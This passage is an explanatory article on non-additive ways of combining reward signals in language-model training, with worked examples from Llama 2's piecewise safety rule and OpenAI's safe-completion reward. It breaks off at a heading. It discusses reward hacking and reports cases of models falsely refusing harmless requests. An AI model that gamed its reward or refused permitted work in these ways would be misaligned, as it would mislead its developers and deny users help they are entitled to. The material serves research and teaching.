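# Gates, Vetoes and Filters: Non-Additive Ways to Combine Reward Signals in Language Model Training

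## What reward signals are and the ways to combine them

In language model training, a reward signal is a number that scores a piece of text the model has written. Higher numbers mark text the developers want more of, and training makes the model more likely to write it. Developers usually want several qualities at once, such as a maths answer that is correct and brief or a chat reply that is helpful and safe, and they tend to have a separate signal for each quality. Most training algorithms accept only one number per response, so developers need a rule for combining the scores. The usual rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. Under a weighted sum, a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. Gates, vetoes, products and filters are different ways to prevent this.

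### Where the scores come from

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The training that follows is called post-training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into fine-tuning on example questions and answers, training on human preferences, and training on answers that a program can verify. The last two typically use rewards.

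The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things, collects rewards and adjusts. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, so the same prompt given twice will usually produce two different responses. Training changes how likely each response is. The whole response usually gets a single score.

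A *reward model* is a second model, usually built from a language model, that outputs such a score. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person (or another model) has marked the better of the two. The standard loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_c) - r(y_r)\big)$$

where $r(y_c)$ is the score of the chosen response, $r(y_r)$ the score of the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead. Only the difference between the scores enters it, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A raw reward-model score therefore has no natural zero and no natural pass mark. That is harmless if one only wants to add scores together, and awkward if one wants to multiply them or set a threshold.

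A *judge* is a language model with written instructions to grade a response or mark it as pass or fail. Lambert reprints an influential judge prompt for comparing two answers. Under its instructions, the judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and must not favor an answer for being longer or coming first.

A *rule check* is an ordinary program. For maths, it extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the known one. If the question asks for the sum of the primes below 20, then 77 earns 1 and anything else earns 0. For code, it runs unit tests, which call the model's program on set inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. The developer already has to choose how to combine the test results, since the reward can be the share of tests that pass, or 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

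All of these can err in two ways. A *false accept* is a bad response that passes a check, such as a program that breaks on an input nobody wrote a test for. A *false reject* is a good response that fails a check, such as the answer "1/2" when the matching program accepts only "0.5".

### The penalty for drifting

Training starts from a model that can already do a great deal, and the reward covers only part of what makes it useful. Developers therefore usually charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. In Lambert's notation, more or less, training maximises

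$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL for short. To estimate it, one samples responses from the current policy and averages $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$. A response that has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start contributes $\log 20$, about 3, before multiplication by $\beta$. The penalty is steepest on text that the starting model would almost never have written, which is often what a policy produces when it has found a quirk in the reward.

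The KL penalty is one more term in a sum, so a large enough reward can outweigh it however far the model drifts. The penalty slows the exploitation of a bad reward but does not rule it out.

### What training does with a score

The simplest way to use a score is *best-of-n selection*, in which the model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

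*Fine-tuning on selected samples*, also called rejection sampling, adds a training step. The model writes many responses per prompt (10 to 30 or more in the successful cases Lambert mentions), a reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune the model on the best. They can select the best responses for each prompt or the best overall. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four responses each, taking the top response for each prompt gives one training sample per prompt. Taking the top five overall gives two samples from one prompt and none from another, whose responses all scored low. Selecting across prompts can therefore drop the hard questions unnoticed.

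*Policy-gradient* methods use the score directly. Each update changes the weights $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes response $y$ more likely, and $\Psi$ is a number derived from the response's score. The update makes the response more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

How much the combination rule matters depends on which of these ways the reward is used. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so two rules that rank responses identically are interchangeable. Under a policy gradient, the sizes of the gaps between scores matter too. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the policy-gradient method GRPO, contrasts it with fine-tuning on correct samples, which reinforces every correct response equally and does not penalize incorrect ones. GRPO also makes incorrect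 responses less likely, and it scales each change to the response's score.

### The group advantage

GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, each response gets a reward $r_i$, and the update uses the *group advantage* in place of $\Psi$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token (word or piece of a word) in the response receives the same advantage.

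Suppose a model gives four responses to a maths question, one correct and three wrong, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.433 if one divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of responses, as in the formula in *Dr. MAS* (2026). The correct response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.58$. Some authors instead divide by the number of responses minus one, as *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does in its two-response example, where rewards of 0 and 1 become $-0.7071$ and $+0.7071$. The choice makes no substantive difference; with the second convention, the four-response group would have advantages of 1.5 and $-0.5$.

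The formula has other consequences for combined rewards. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Advantages are also relative, so a wrong response can have a positive advantage if others in its group scored worse. The overall scale of the rewards has no effect, so rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0. Liu and colleagues object that this loses information. In a group of two where one response earns neither of two rewards, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. They instead standardise each signal separately within the group and then add the results. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, so it preserves the scale.

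### Reward hacking, and what a sum permits

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward while the quality it was meant to measure falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas a policy that over-optimises its reward may also earn high scores on new prompts, but those scores no longer track the intended quality.

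Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, use a formal version that they take from earlier work by Skalse and others. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average measured reward of a policy and $J^*(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress and is a loss.

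A weighted sum can rank a worse policy above a better one even when every signal is accurate. Suppose correctness has weight 0.8 and brevity has weight 0.2, but the developer cares only about correctness. A policy that gets 60% of its answers right and always writes at length earns $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. Another that gets 40% right and is always brief earns $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.52$. The second policy earns more reward with a third fewer correct answers. Because both signals are accurate, Li and colleagues attribute the problem to how they are combined. They reserve the name *multi-reward hacking* for cases where the policy that maximises the combined reward is worse, by the true reward, than some alternative.

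Whether the second policy's trade counts as hacking depends on the true reward. If the developer really would give up 20 points of accuracy for uniformly short answers, the policy did nothing wrong, since it made a trade that the weights favored. The same weighted sum may suit one developer and not another. But people seldom choose weights by asking what they would trade. Li and colleagues describe the choice in current practice as an engineering decision, with teams tuning the weights project by project.

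Nor does a small weight offer the protection one might expect. Let correctness have weight 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and suppose all four responses to a hard question are wrong, one of them short. The rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the short wrong answer gets an advantage of 1.73, precisely what a lone correct answer would have got. On that prompt the division by the standard deviation has erased the weight. (Li and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, and test in training runs, that sums favour whichever signal is easier to earn.)

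### Four responses under four rules

The rules differ most clearly when there are two yes-or-no signals. Let $C$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $S$ be 1 for a short response and 0 for a long one. The rules are the equal-weight sum $(C+S)/2$, the product $C \times S$, the minimum $\min(C,S)$, and a conditional reward that gives 0.5 for a correct but long response and 1 for a correct and short one.

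| Response | Equal-weight sum | Product | Minimum | Conditional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and long | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong and short | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum gives a wrong short answer the same reward as a correct long one. The other rules give no reward for brevity alone, but they differ on the correct long answer. The product and the minimum give it zero, the same as a wrong answer, while the conditional reward gives it half.

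An *AND rule* gives a reward only when every signal passes. A *conditional reward* always includes the primary signal (correctness, in the table) and adds the secondary one (brevity) only when the primary one passes. Both prevent a model from trading correctness for brevity, and people easily confuse them because both gate on correctness. The AND rule also gates on brevity, so a correct answer that is too long gets no reward.

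If the four responses form one group, their group advantages are as follows.

| Response | Equal-weight sum | Product or minimum | Conditional reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | +1.41 | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| Correct and long | 0 | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | −0.58 | −0.90 |
| Wrong and long | −1.41 | −0.58 | −0.90 |

An AND rule penalizes the correct long answer exactly as much as the wrong ones, making it less likely, while the conditional reward makes it slightly more likely. The two rules differ more on a hard question that the policy can only answer correctly at length. If one response is correct and long and the other three are wrong, the AND rule gives all four zero reward and the policy learns nothing, while the conditional reward gives the correct response the full advantage of 1.73.

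However, the conditional reward does not always favour a correct long answer. If the other three responses in its group are correct and short, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the long one gets an advantage of $-1.73$. The reward therefore still encourages brevity, but only when the group contains correct short answers to compare with the long one. Length makes no difference among wrong answers.

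An AND rule is the better choice where partial success has no value. For example, a helpful reply that reveals someone's private data should probably earn nothing for its helpfulness. An AND rule is less suitable for grading proofs on both correctness and length, because a correct proof that runs a page too long still has value.

Li and colleagues write the conditional reward as a formula, for a primary signal $R_P$ and an auxiliary signal $R_A$:

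$$R_P \, \frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, it gives the last column of the reward table; a smaller $\lambda$ makes brevity matter less. Liu and colleagues get the same effect by setting the easier reward to zero unless the harder one reaches a threshold. Adding the two then gives 2, 1, 0 and 0 for the four responses, which is double the rewards in the table, so the group advantages are the same.

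The formula is also a product, but a product acts as an AND rule only if the second factor can reach zero, and here, with $\lambda = 1$, it never falls below 0.5. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a paper on overlong answers, shows that multiplying a task reward by a length factor is equivalent to a gate on success when the task reward is 0 or 1. When the task reward can take values in between, the multiplication acts as a soft gate, and length counts for more as the task score rises.

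The product and the minimum also give different results when scores are fractional. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, and a second scores 0.6 on both. The first has the higher average (0.65 against 0.60), the second has the higher minimum (0.6 against 0.4), and both have a product of 0.36. With a product, a high score can still offset a low one unless the low one is zero, while the minimum depends only on the lowest score.

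### The families of rules

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a broad manual, lists five strategies for combining rewards. One is the weighted sum. Another standardises each signal before summing, which changes how much of one signal is needed to offset another but still allows the trade-off. A *lexicographic* rule ranks the signals by priority and uses a lower one only to break ties in a higher one. This is close to the conditional reward in the table, except that a lexicographic rule would also rank a short wrong answer above a long wrong one. *Pareto* methods maintain several policies, each with a different balance of the signals, and leave the choice between them until later. The fifth strategy, constraints, is one of the rules that block trade-offs outright.

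*FACES* (2026), a paper on models for emotional-support conversation, uses the word "non-compensatory" for its own rule of this kind. The paper grants that a sum gives training a smooth signal, and objects that a strong score for understanding the user can hide a poor choice of how to respond. It also warns that multiplying every score together makes training too sensitive to noise, since one mistaken low score drags down the whole reward. Its compromise is to pool the scores for understanding first, and to let only that pooled score and the scores for strategy and response quality limit the total. The main families of non-additive rule are these:

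- A *piecewise rule* uses a different formula depending on where one of the signals falls. In the rule for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model, the safety score replaces the helpfulness score in certain cases.
- A *product* multiplies the scores, so that a zero anywhere makes the total zero.
- A *hard constraint* sets a requirement in place of a price: maximise the primary reward among responses that meet a stated condition. A rule check or a judge decides whether the response meets it.
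- A *veto* is a check that can cancel a reward but never adds to it. Developers usually aim one at a specific known fault. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) has both a veto against reward hacking and a separate gate that depends on the prompt.
- A *conditional reward* pays a secondary signal only when the primary one passes. *CONCUR* (2026) applies the idea across several tasks, each with its own primary: correctness for maths, the share of unit tests passed for code. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, recommends gating on correctness once a policy has started to hack a reward with several objectives.
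- A *filter* discards samples before training sees them. If the developers then fine-tune on what remains, the discarded responses exert no push in either direction, whereas a response with zero reward in a GRPO group can still have a negative advantage.
- A *vote* takes verdicts from several judges or checks and passes a response when enough of them agree. Requiring all of them to agree is an AND rule over verdicts, and it rejects a good response whenever a single judge gets it wrong; a two-out-of-three vote can absorb one such mistake, at the cost of letting through a bad response that fools two judges.

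## Llama 2's rule: the safety score replaces the helpfulness score

The best-known early piecewise rule comes from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward that uses either a response's safety score or its helpfulness score, and never adds the two.

### Two reward models

A response can be both helpful and unsafe. Touvron and colleagues give the example of detailed instructions for making a bomb. Earlier work had found that helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, and Meta's team expected a single reward model to struggle with both. It would have to learn which of two responses is better and also whether the prompt is adversarial, meaning written to draw out harmful text.

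Meta therefore collected helpfulness and safety comparisons under separate guidelines and trained one reward model mainly on each set. About 10% of the safety model's training data concerned helpfulness, and the helpfulness model's data included some safety comparisons.

Each model predicted annotators' choices better than the other did on its own kind of data. On the helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of pairs and the safety model on 56.2%. Guessing would get 50%. On the safety test set, the safety model was only slightly ahead, with 64.5% against 62.8%. Many pairs were near ties, and where annotators had called one response significantly better, the safety model got 94.3% of the safety pairs right. These results are consistent with the case for two models but do not test it, because the comparison does not include a single model trained on all the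 data.

Two of the published examples show how far the scores can differ. An explanation of how to set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell customers cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

### The rule

Write $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The combined reward is

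$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as safety-related, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The tagged prompts are those that, in the team's view, might elicit unsafe responses.

A cutoff needs a score with some absolute meaning, and the standard loss for reward models does not provide one. Meta's annotators also labelled responses as safe or unsafe, and an extra term in the loss trained the safety model to tell them apart. With that term, the share of unsafe responses scoring below 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

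Two further steps turn $R_c$ into the number used in training:

$$\tilde R_c = \mathrm{whiten}\big(\mathrm{logit}(R_c)\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(s) = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The logit undoes the logistic function and stretches the ends of the scale. Moving from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the logit by 0.04, and moving from 0.98 to 0.99 raises it by 0.70. Whitening usually means subtracting a batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both steps preserve the ranking of responses within a batch. Meta's team used them to make training more stable and to keep the reward in proportion to the KL penalty, whose coefficient $\beta$ was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

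Meta used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that here drew one response per prompt. Meta added PPO late in a series of five model versions. The earlier versions relied on fine-tuning with selected samples.

### Crossing the cutoff

Here is what the rule does to four responses to untagged prompts.

| Helpfulness | Safety | Reward | Logit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
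| 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.90 | +2.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.05 | −2.9 |

For the helpful response, raising the safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 raises the logit by 4. Raising it further, even to 1, adds nothing. The Ponzi explanation, with its safety score of 0.21, would receive its full helpfulness score of 0.98 on an untagged prompt.

The KL penalty does little to restrain a jump of that size. If the logits in a batch have a standard deviation of 2, the jump is 2 after whitening. With $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty cancels it only when the log ratio of the response's current probability to its original probability has grown by 200. Small errors in the safety score matter a great deal near 0.15 and hardly at all elsewhere. Multiplying the two scores would give a smoother reward, which would rise only from 0.126 to 0.144 for the helpful response.

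In the last two rows of the table, the unhelpful response becomes safer but its reward falls, so the rule is not monotone in safety. This can happen whenever helpfulness is below the safety cutoff of 0.15, because a safety score just under the cutoff then gives a higher reward than one that passes. For example, a refusal with a helpfulness of 0.05 and a safety of 0.95 gets a reward of 0.05, while an unsafe answer with a safety of 0.10 gets 0.10.

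The reversal probably did limited harm, because both rewards are low and a policy that can write a safe and helpful answer would earn far more by doing so. It would matter most on untagged harmful prompts, where a refusal is the right response and every safe response may score low for helpfulness. If the rule used the smaller of the two scores whenever the safety score fell below the cutoff, the unhelpful response would earn 0.05 in both rows and the reversal would disappear. The jump for the helpful response would remain.

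### How much the cutoff catches

Touvron and colleagues report that a cutoff of 0.15 gives a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set. This means that 89% of the responses scoring below the cutoff were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored below it. The other 45% were false accepts.

Across Meta's safety comparisons, about 44% of the responses were unsafe. If the test set has the same mix, 440 of every 1,000 responses are unsafe, and the cutoff catches 242 of them and misses 198. It also wrongly flags about 30 of the 560 safe responses. A cutoff of 0.5 would catch 90.4% of the unsafe responses, presumably with more safe responses wrongly flagged, though Touvron and colleagues do not report the precision at that cutoff.

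The misses matter only on untagged prompts, where the cutoff serves as a backstop. On tagged prompts, the reward is always the safety score, however high or low, so an unsafe response that scores 0.3 gets a reward of only 0.3.

The test-set figures may be a poor guide for those prompts, however. If only 10 of 1,000 responses to untagged prompts are unsafe, and the safety model makes errors at the same rates as before, the cutoff flags five or six unsafe responses and about 53 safe ones. Roughly nine in ten flagged responses are then safe. The real share is probably lower, since ordinary answers to harmless questions seldom look unsafe. Still, the risk of false positives is a reason to set the cutoff low and accept modest recall.

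### Tagged prompts and refusals

On a tagged prompt, the helpfulness score has no influence, so a flat refusal and a careful, informative answer get the same reward if their safety scores are equal.

Touvron and colleagues print several responses to a request for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. The responses come from models fine-tuned with increasing amounts of safety data, and the piecewise reward played no part in producing them. But five of them have both a safety score and a helpfulness score, so one can calculate the reward the rule would give each one.

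| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward if untagged | Reward if tagged | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, with a short caution | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Insults, with a longer caution | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Declines, then offers milder jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Declines, with advice on tasteful humour | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
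| Declines, with similar advice | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

Without a tag, the highest-scoring response is a set of insults with a safety score just above the cutoff. With a tag, it is a refusal that contains no jokes. The plain average gives the highest score to the response that declines the insults but still offers something usable, which is arguably the best of the five. The weighted sum therefore does narrowly better here, but this depends on the scale, because averaging the logits instead puts the refusal with a safety score of 0.94 first. One prompt cannot settle which rule is better, but it shows how much the result of Llama 2's rule depends on the tag.

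Tagging a harmless prompt could reward a needless refusal. Touvron and colleagues asked the same series of models what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The model with no safety data wrongly described a savoury dish and scored 0.53 for safety and 0.18 for helpfulness. The model with the most safety data refused to discuss it and scored 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. If that prompt were tagged, only the safety scores would count, so the refusal would earn far more than the attempt to answer.

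The safety score may still reward some helpfulness. Meta's guidelines called for safe responses that explain the risks and provide further information where possible, so annotators had reason to prefer an informative refusal to a bare one. Including helpfulness data in the safety model's training mix also improved its accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe. But the safety model matches annotators' preferences on only 56.2% of helpfulness comparisons, which makes it a weak substitute for the helpfulness score.

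### What Meta measured

To see what safety training did, Touvron and colleagues compared two intermediate versions of the model, only one of which was trained with adversarial prompts during reinforcement learning. That version had higher safety scores on the safety test set, with fewer responses scoring near zero, and its helpfulness scores on the helpfulness test set did not drop noticeably.

The scores in that comparison came from Meta's own reward models, and training was designed to raise those same scores. In a separate check, the average reward-model score rose with human annotators' quality ratings, which gives the scores some independent support. Human raters also judged responses to nearly 2,000 adversarial prompts, and a majority of three raters decided whether each response broke the safety guidelines. Llama 2-Chat's violation rates were similar to or lower than those of the other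 chat models in the test, including ChatGPT.

A model can have a low violation rate and still be unhelpful. Falcon, an open chat model, had a violation rate of 3.88%, close to the 4.45% of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, but its answers were usually only a sentence or two long and raters found them much less helpful.

The main evidence on over-refusal comes from another experiment, in which the team kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 samples. Average helpfulness scores stayed level as safety scores rose. False refusals on ordinary helpfulness prompts rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 borderline prompts, which are harmless but contain alarming words, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. One refused request was for a recipe for "Christmas crack", which the model took for an illegal drug.

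Meta trained these models by supervised fine-tuning on example responses, without the piecewise reward. The rise in refusals is therefore evidence about safety data and cannot be attributed to the rule. The released model also had other safety training, including context distillation, in which Meta generated answers with a safety instruction in the prompt, then trained the model to give such answers without the instruction. This can also cause false refusals when applied to harmless prompts. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases "our safety tuning goes too far", with the model declining reasonable requests or adding too many warnings, but their results do not show how much of this the reward caused.

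The Llama 2 paper doesn't compare the rule with a weighted sum of the two scores. A fair comparison would repeat the PPO stage with the same prompts, reward models and KL penalty, change only the combined reward $R_c$, and have people count both violations and false refusals. Llama 2-Chat shows that a model trained partly with this rule can do well on safety, but without that comparison we don't know whether a weighted sum would have done as well.

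### Meta's later recipes

Meta changed its approach with Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a single reward model that covers different capabilities. Meta used it to select responses for fine-tuning and combined them with other data. Meta then applied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses and needs no reward score. It repeated this cycle six times. Lambert and Timbers, in slides for a course based on Lambert's textbook, write that the reward model now "only filters".

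Meta had also tried PPO for Llama 3, but found that DPO took less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Those reasons concern the training algorithm, so they are not evidence against the piecewise rule, which had no use in a recipe without PPO.

Meta later balanced safety and helpfulness through the training data instead. It mixed adversarial prompts with similar-looking borderline ones that the model ought to answer, and tracked the rates of safety violations and false refusals. The best mix depended on model size, with the 8-billion-parameter model needing a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion one to reach comparable safety. A mixing ratio acts more like a weight than a gate, since changing it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The advantage over Llama 2's reward is that Meta measured both errors while choosing the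 ratio.

A hard safety check remained outside training in Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that can block prompts and responses once a model is in use. In Meta's English tests, applying it to both prompts and responses cut violations by 86% and raised false refusals by 102%.

Llama 4 returned to reinforcement learning on fresh samples. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then DPO. Meta kept the fine-tuning and DPO light because too much of them had restricted what the model could explore. On safety in training, the post mentions only "the right level of safety data at each stage" and gives no reward formula. It reports that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% for Llama 3.3 to below 2% for Llama 4.

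Meta has published even less about how it trained Muse Spark, the first model in the family that followed Llama. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that reinforcement learning for Muse Spark included a penalty for excessive reasoning tokens, but that Meta did not disclose its training data and methods. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, does give results on OR-Bench, a test of false refusals where lower scores are better. Muse Spark scored 8.0, close to GPT-5.4's 8.3 but well above Claude Opus 4.6's 2.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2.1.

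## Multiplying scores so that one failure cancels the rest

Multiplying the scores avoids the jump at the cutoff in Llama 2's rule. If two scores both run from 0 to 1, their product is a graded "and". It reaches 1 only when both scores are 1, and it falls smoothly towards 0 as either score does.

If the reward is the product $hs$ of helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, an increase in $h$ raises the reward by that increase times $s$. Extra helpfulness therefore adds little to the reward for a rather unsafe response and nothing for a completely unsafe one. Under a weighted sum, it adds the same amount however safe the response is. A product still allows trade-offs, but they are proportional, so a response that is half as safe and twice as helpful gets the same reward.

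### OpenAI's safe-completion reward

OpenAI multiplied scores in the safety training of GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method and the problem it was meant to solve. Earlier OpenAI models learned to judge the request, then either comply in full or refuse. The paper shows how this went wrong when o3, one of those earlier reasoning models, received two requests for the same electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered the request that read like a technical exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, though the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

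Safe-completion training scores the response instead. One reward model gives a safety score $s$, which is 1 for full compliance with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a borderline, low-severity one. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, which Yuan and colleagues call direct helpfulness, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives, which they call indirect helpfulness. GPT-5's answer to the pyrotechnics question was indirectly helpful. It declined to give figures, pointed to safety standards and licensed professionals, and offered to draft a checklist for equipment vendors. Without credit for indirect helpfulness, every refusal would have an $h$ near zero, and its product would be about as low as that of a dangerous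 answer.

Here are three possible responses to a dual-use request, meaning one that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The scores are invented.

| Response | $h$ | $s$ | Product | Equal-weight sum | Sum with weight 0.75 on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full unsafe answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

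The product and the equal-weight sum both rank the safe partial answer first. For these three responses, the equal-weight sum is exactly half the product plus 0.5. The group advantage removes both the shift and the scale, so either rule would give GRPO the same training signal. The sum goes wrong when helpfulness has more weight. When the helpfulness weight is above about 0.53, the unsafe answer scores higher than the bare refusal, and above about 0.71 it also scores higher than the partial answer.

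Even with equal weights, the sum and the product treat a group of completely unsafe responses differently. The sum favours the most helpful response, which for a request about explosives is likely to be the most dangerous. The product gives every response zero, so it favours none of them. The two rules can also rank responses with middling scores differently. A response with $h = 0.95$ and $s = 0.3$ scores higher than one with $h = 0.5$ and $s = 0.7$ under the equal-weight sum (0.625 against 0.60) but lower under the product (0.285 against 0.35).

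The comedy-roast responses in the Llama 2 paper provide a small test of multiplication on real scores. Multiplying each response's safety and helpfulness scores gives 0.44 to the one that declines the insults and offers milder jokes, 0.39 and 0.35 to the two that decline and give advice, and 0.12 and 0.03 to the two that contain the insults. This ranks the milder jokes first, which Llama 2's own rule does not do whether or not the prompt is tagged.

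### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the first pair were similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training: one had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. This comparison is more realistic, but it is weaker evidence about the cause of any difference because the two models also differed in architecture, data and general ability.

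The test prompts were about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT traffic, about two-thirds of which concerned illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A grading model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, marked each response safe or unsafe, and rated the safe responses for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the matched pair, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose a little on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than a point on malicious ones. Some of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the rating scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, a response that offers safety education 2, and one with concrete alternatives 3. A model that learns to add such material to its refusals will score higher even though it still declines the request. Human feedback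 is needed to establish whether users find the additions useful.

OpenAI therefore also hired human reviewers to compare responses to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour. Three to five people judged each comparison without seeing OpenAI's content policy or which model wrote each response.

| Human judgement | Matched pair: refusal training | Matched pair: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
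|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, share rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Helpfulness, win rate | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Mean safety rating, 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |

The win rates leave out ties, so they do not add up to 1. The helpfulness gain in the matched pair is large. The safety gain is small but statistically significant on the mean rating, and the share of responses that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third. Reviewers also favoured the safe-completion models when asked which response better balanced helping and avoiding harm.

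The remaining failures were milder as well. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe responses, so the gap in harmful responses overall was wider. But both figures come from the production pair, which also differed in many other ways. In the matched pair, safety on the biology prompts was about equal and helpfulness rose by roughly half a point.

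A reward that penalises violations by severity should lead to milder failures, and another result from the matched pair fits this. On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal model, but Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. Refusal training gives a model no reason to approach the limit of what is allowed on such prompts, whereas the multiplied reward favours helpfulness up to that limit and slightly past it.

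None of this shows that multiplying scores is better than adding them, because the baseline was refusal training, and safe-completion training differed from it in several ways at once. Its supervised fine-tuning examples taught three kinds of response (a full answer, high-level guidance, or a refusal with a redirection), and its reward gave credit for helpful refusals. OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour to judge a response by whether it would materially help someone do harm, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable. A model trained with the same examples, policy and scores, but with a weighted sum instead of the product, might have done about as well. The three-response table suggests that for many groups of responses, the sum and the product would have pushed the model in much the same direction.

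### Whether OpenAI still multiplies

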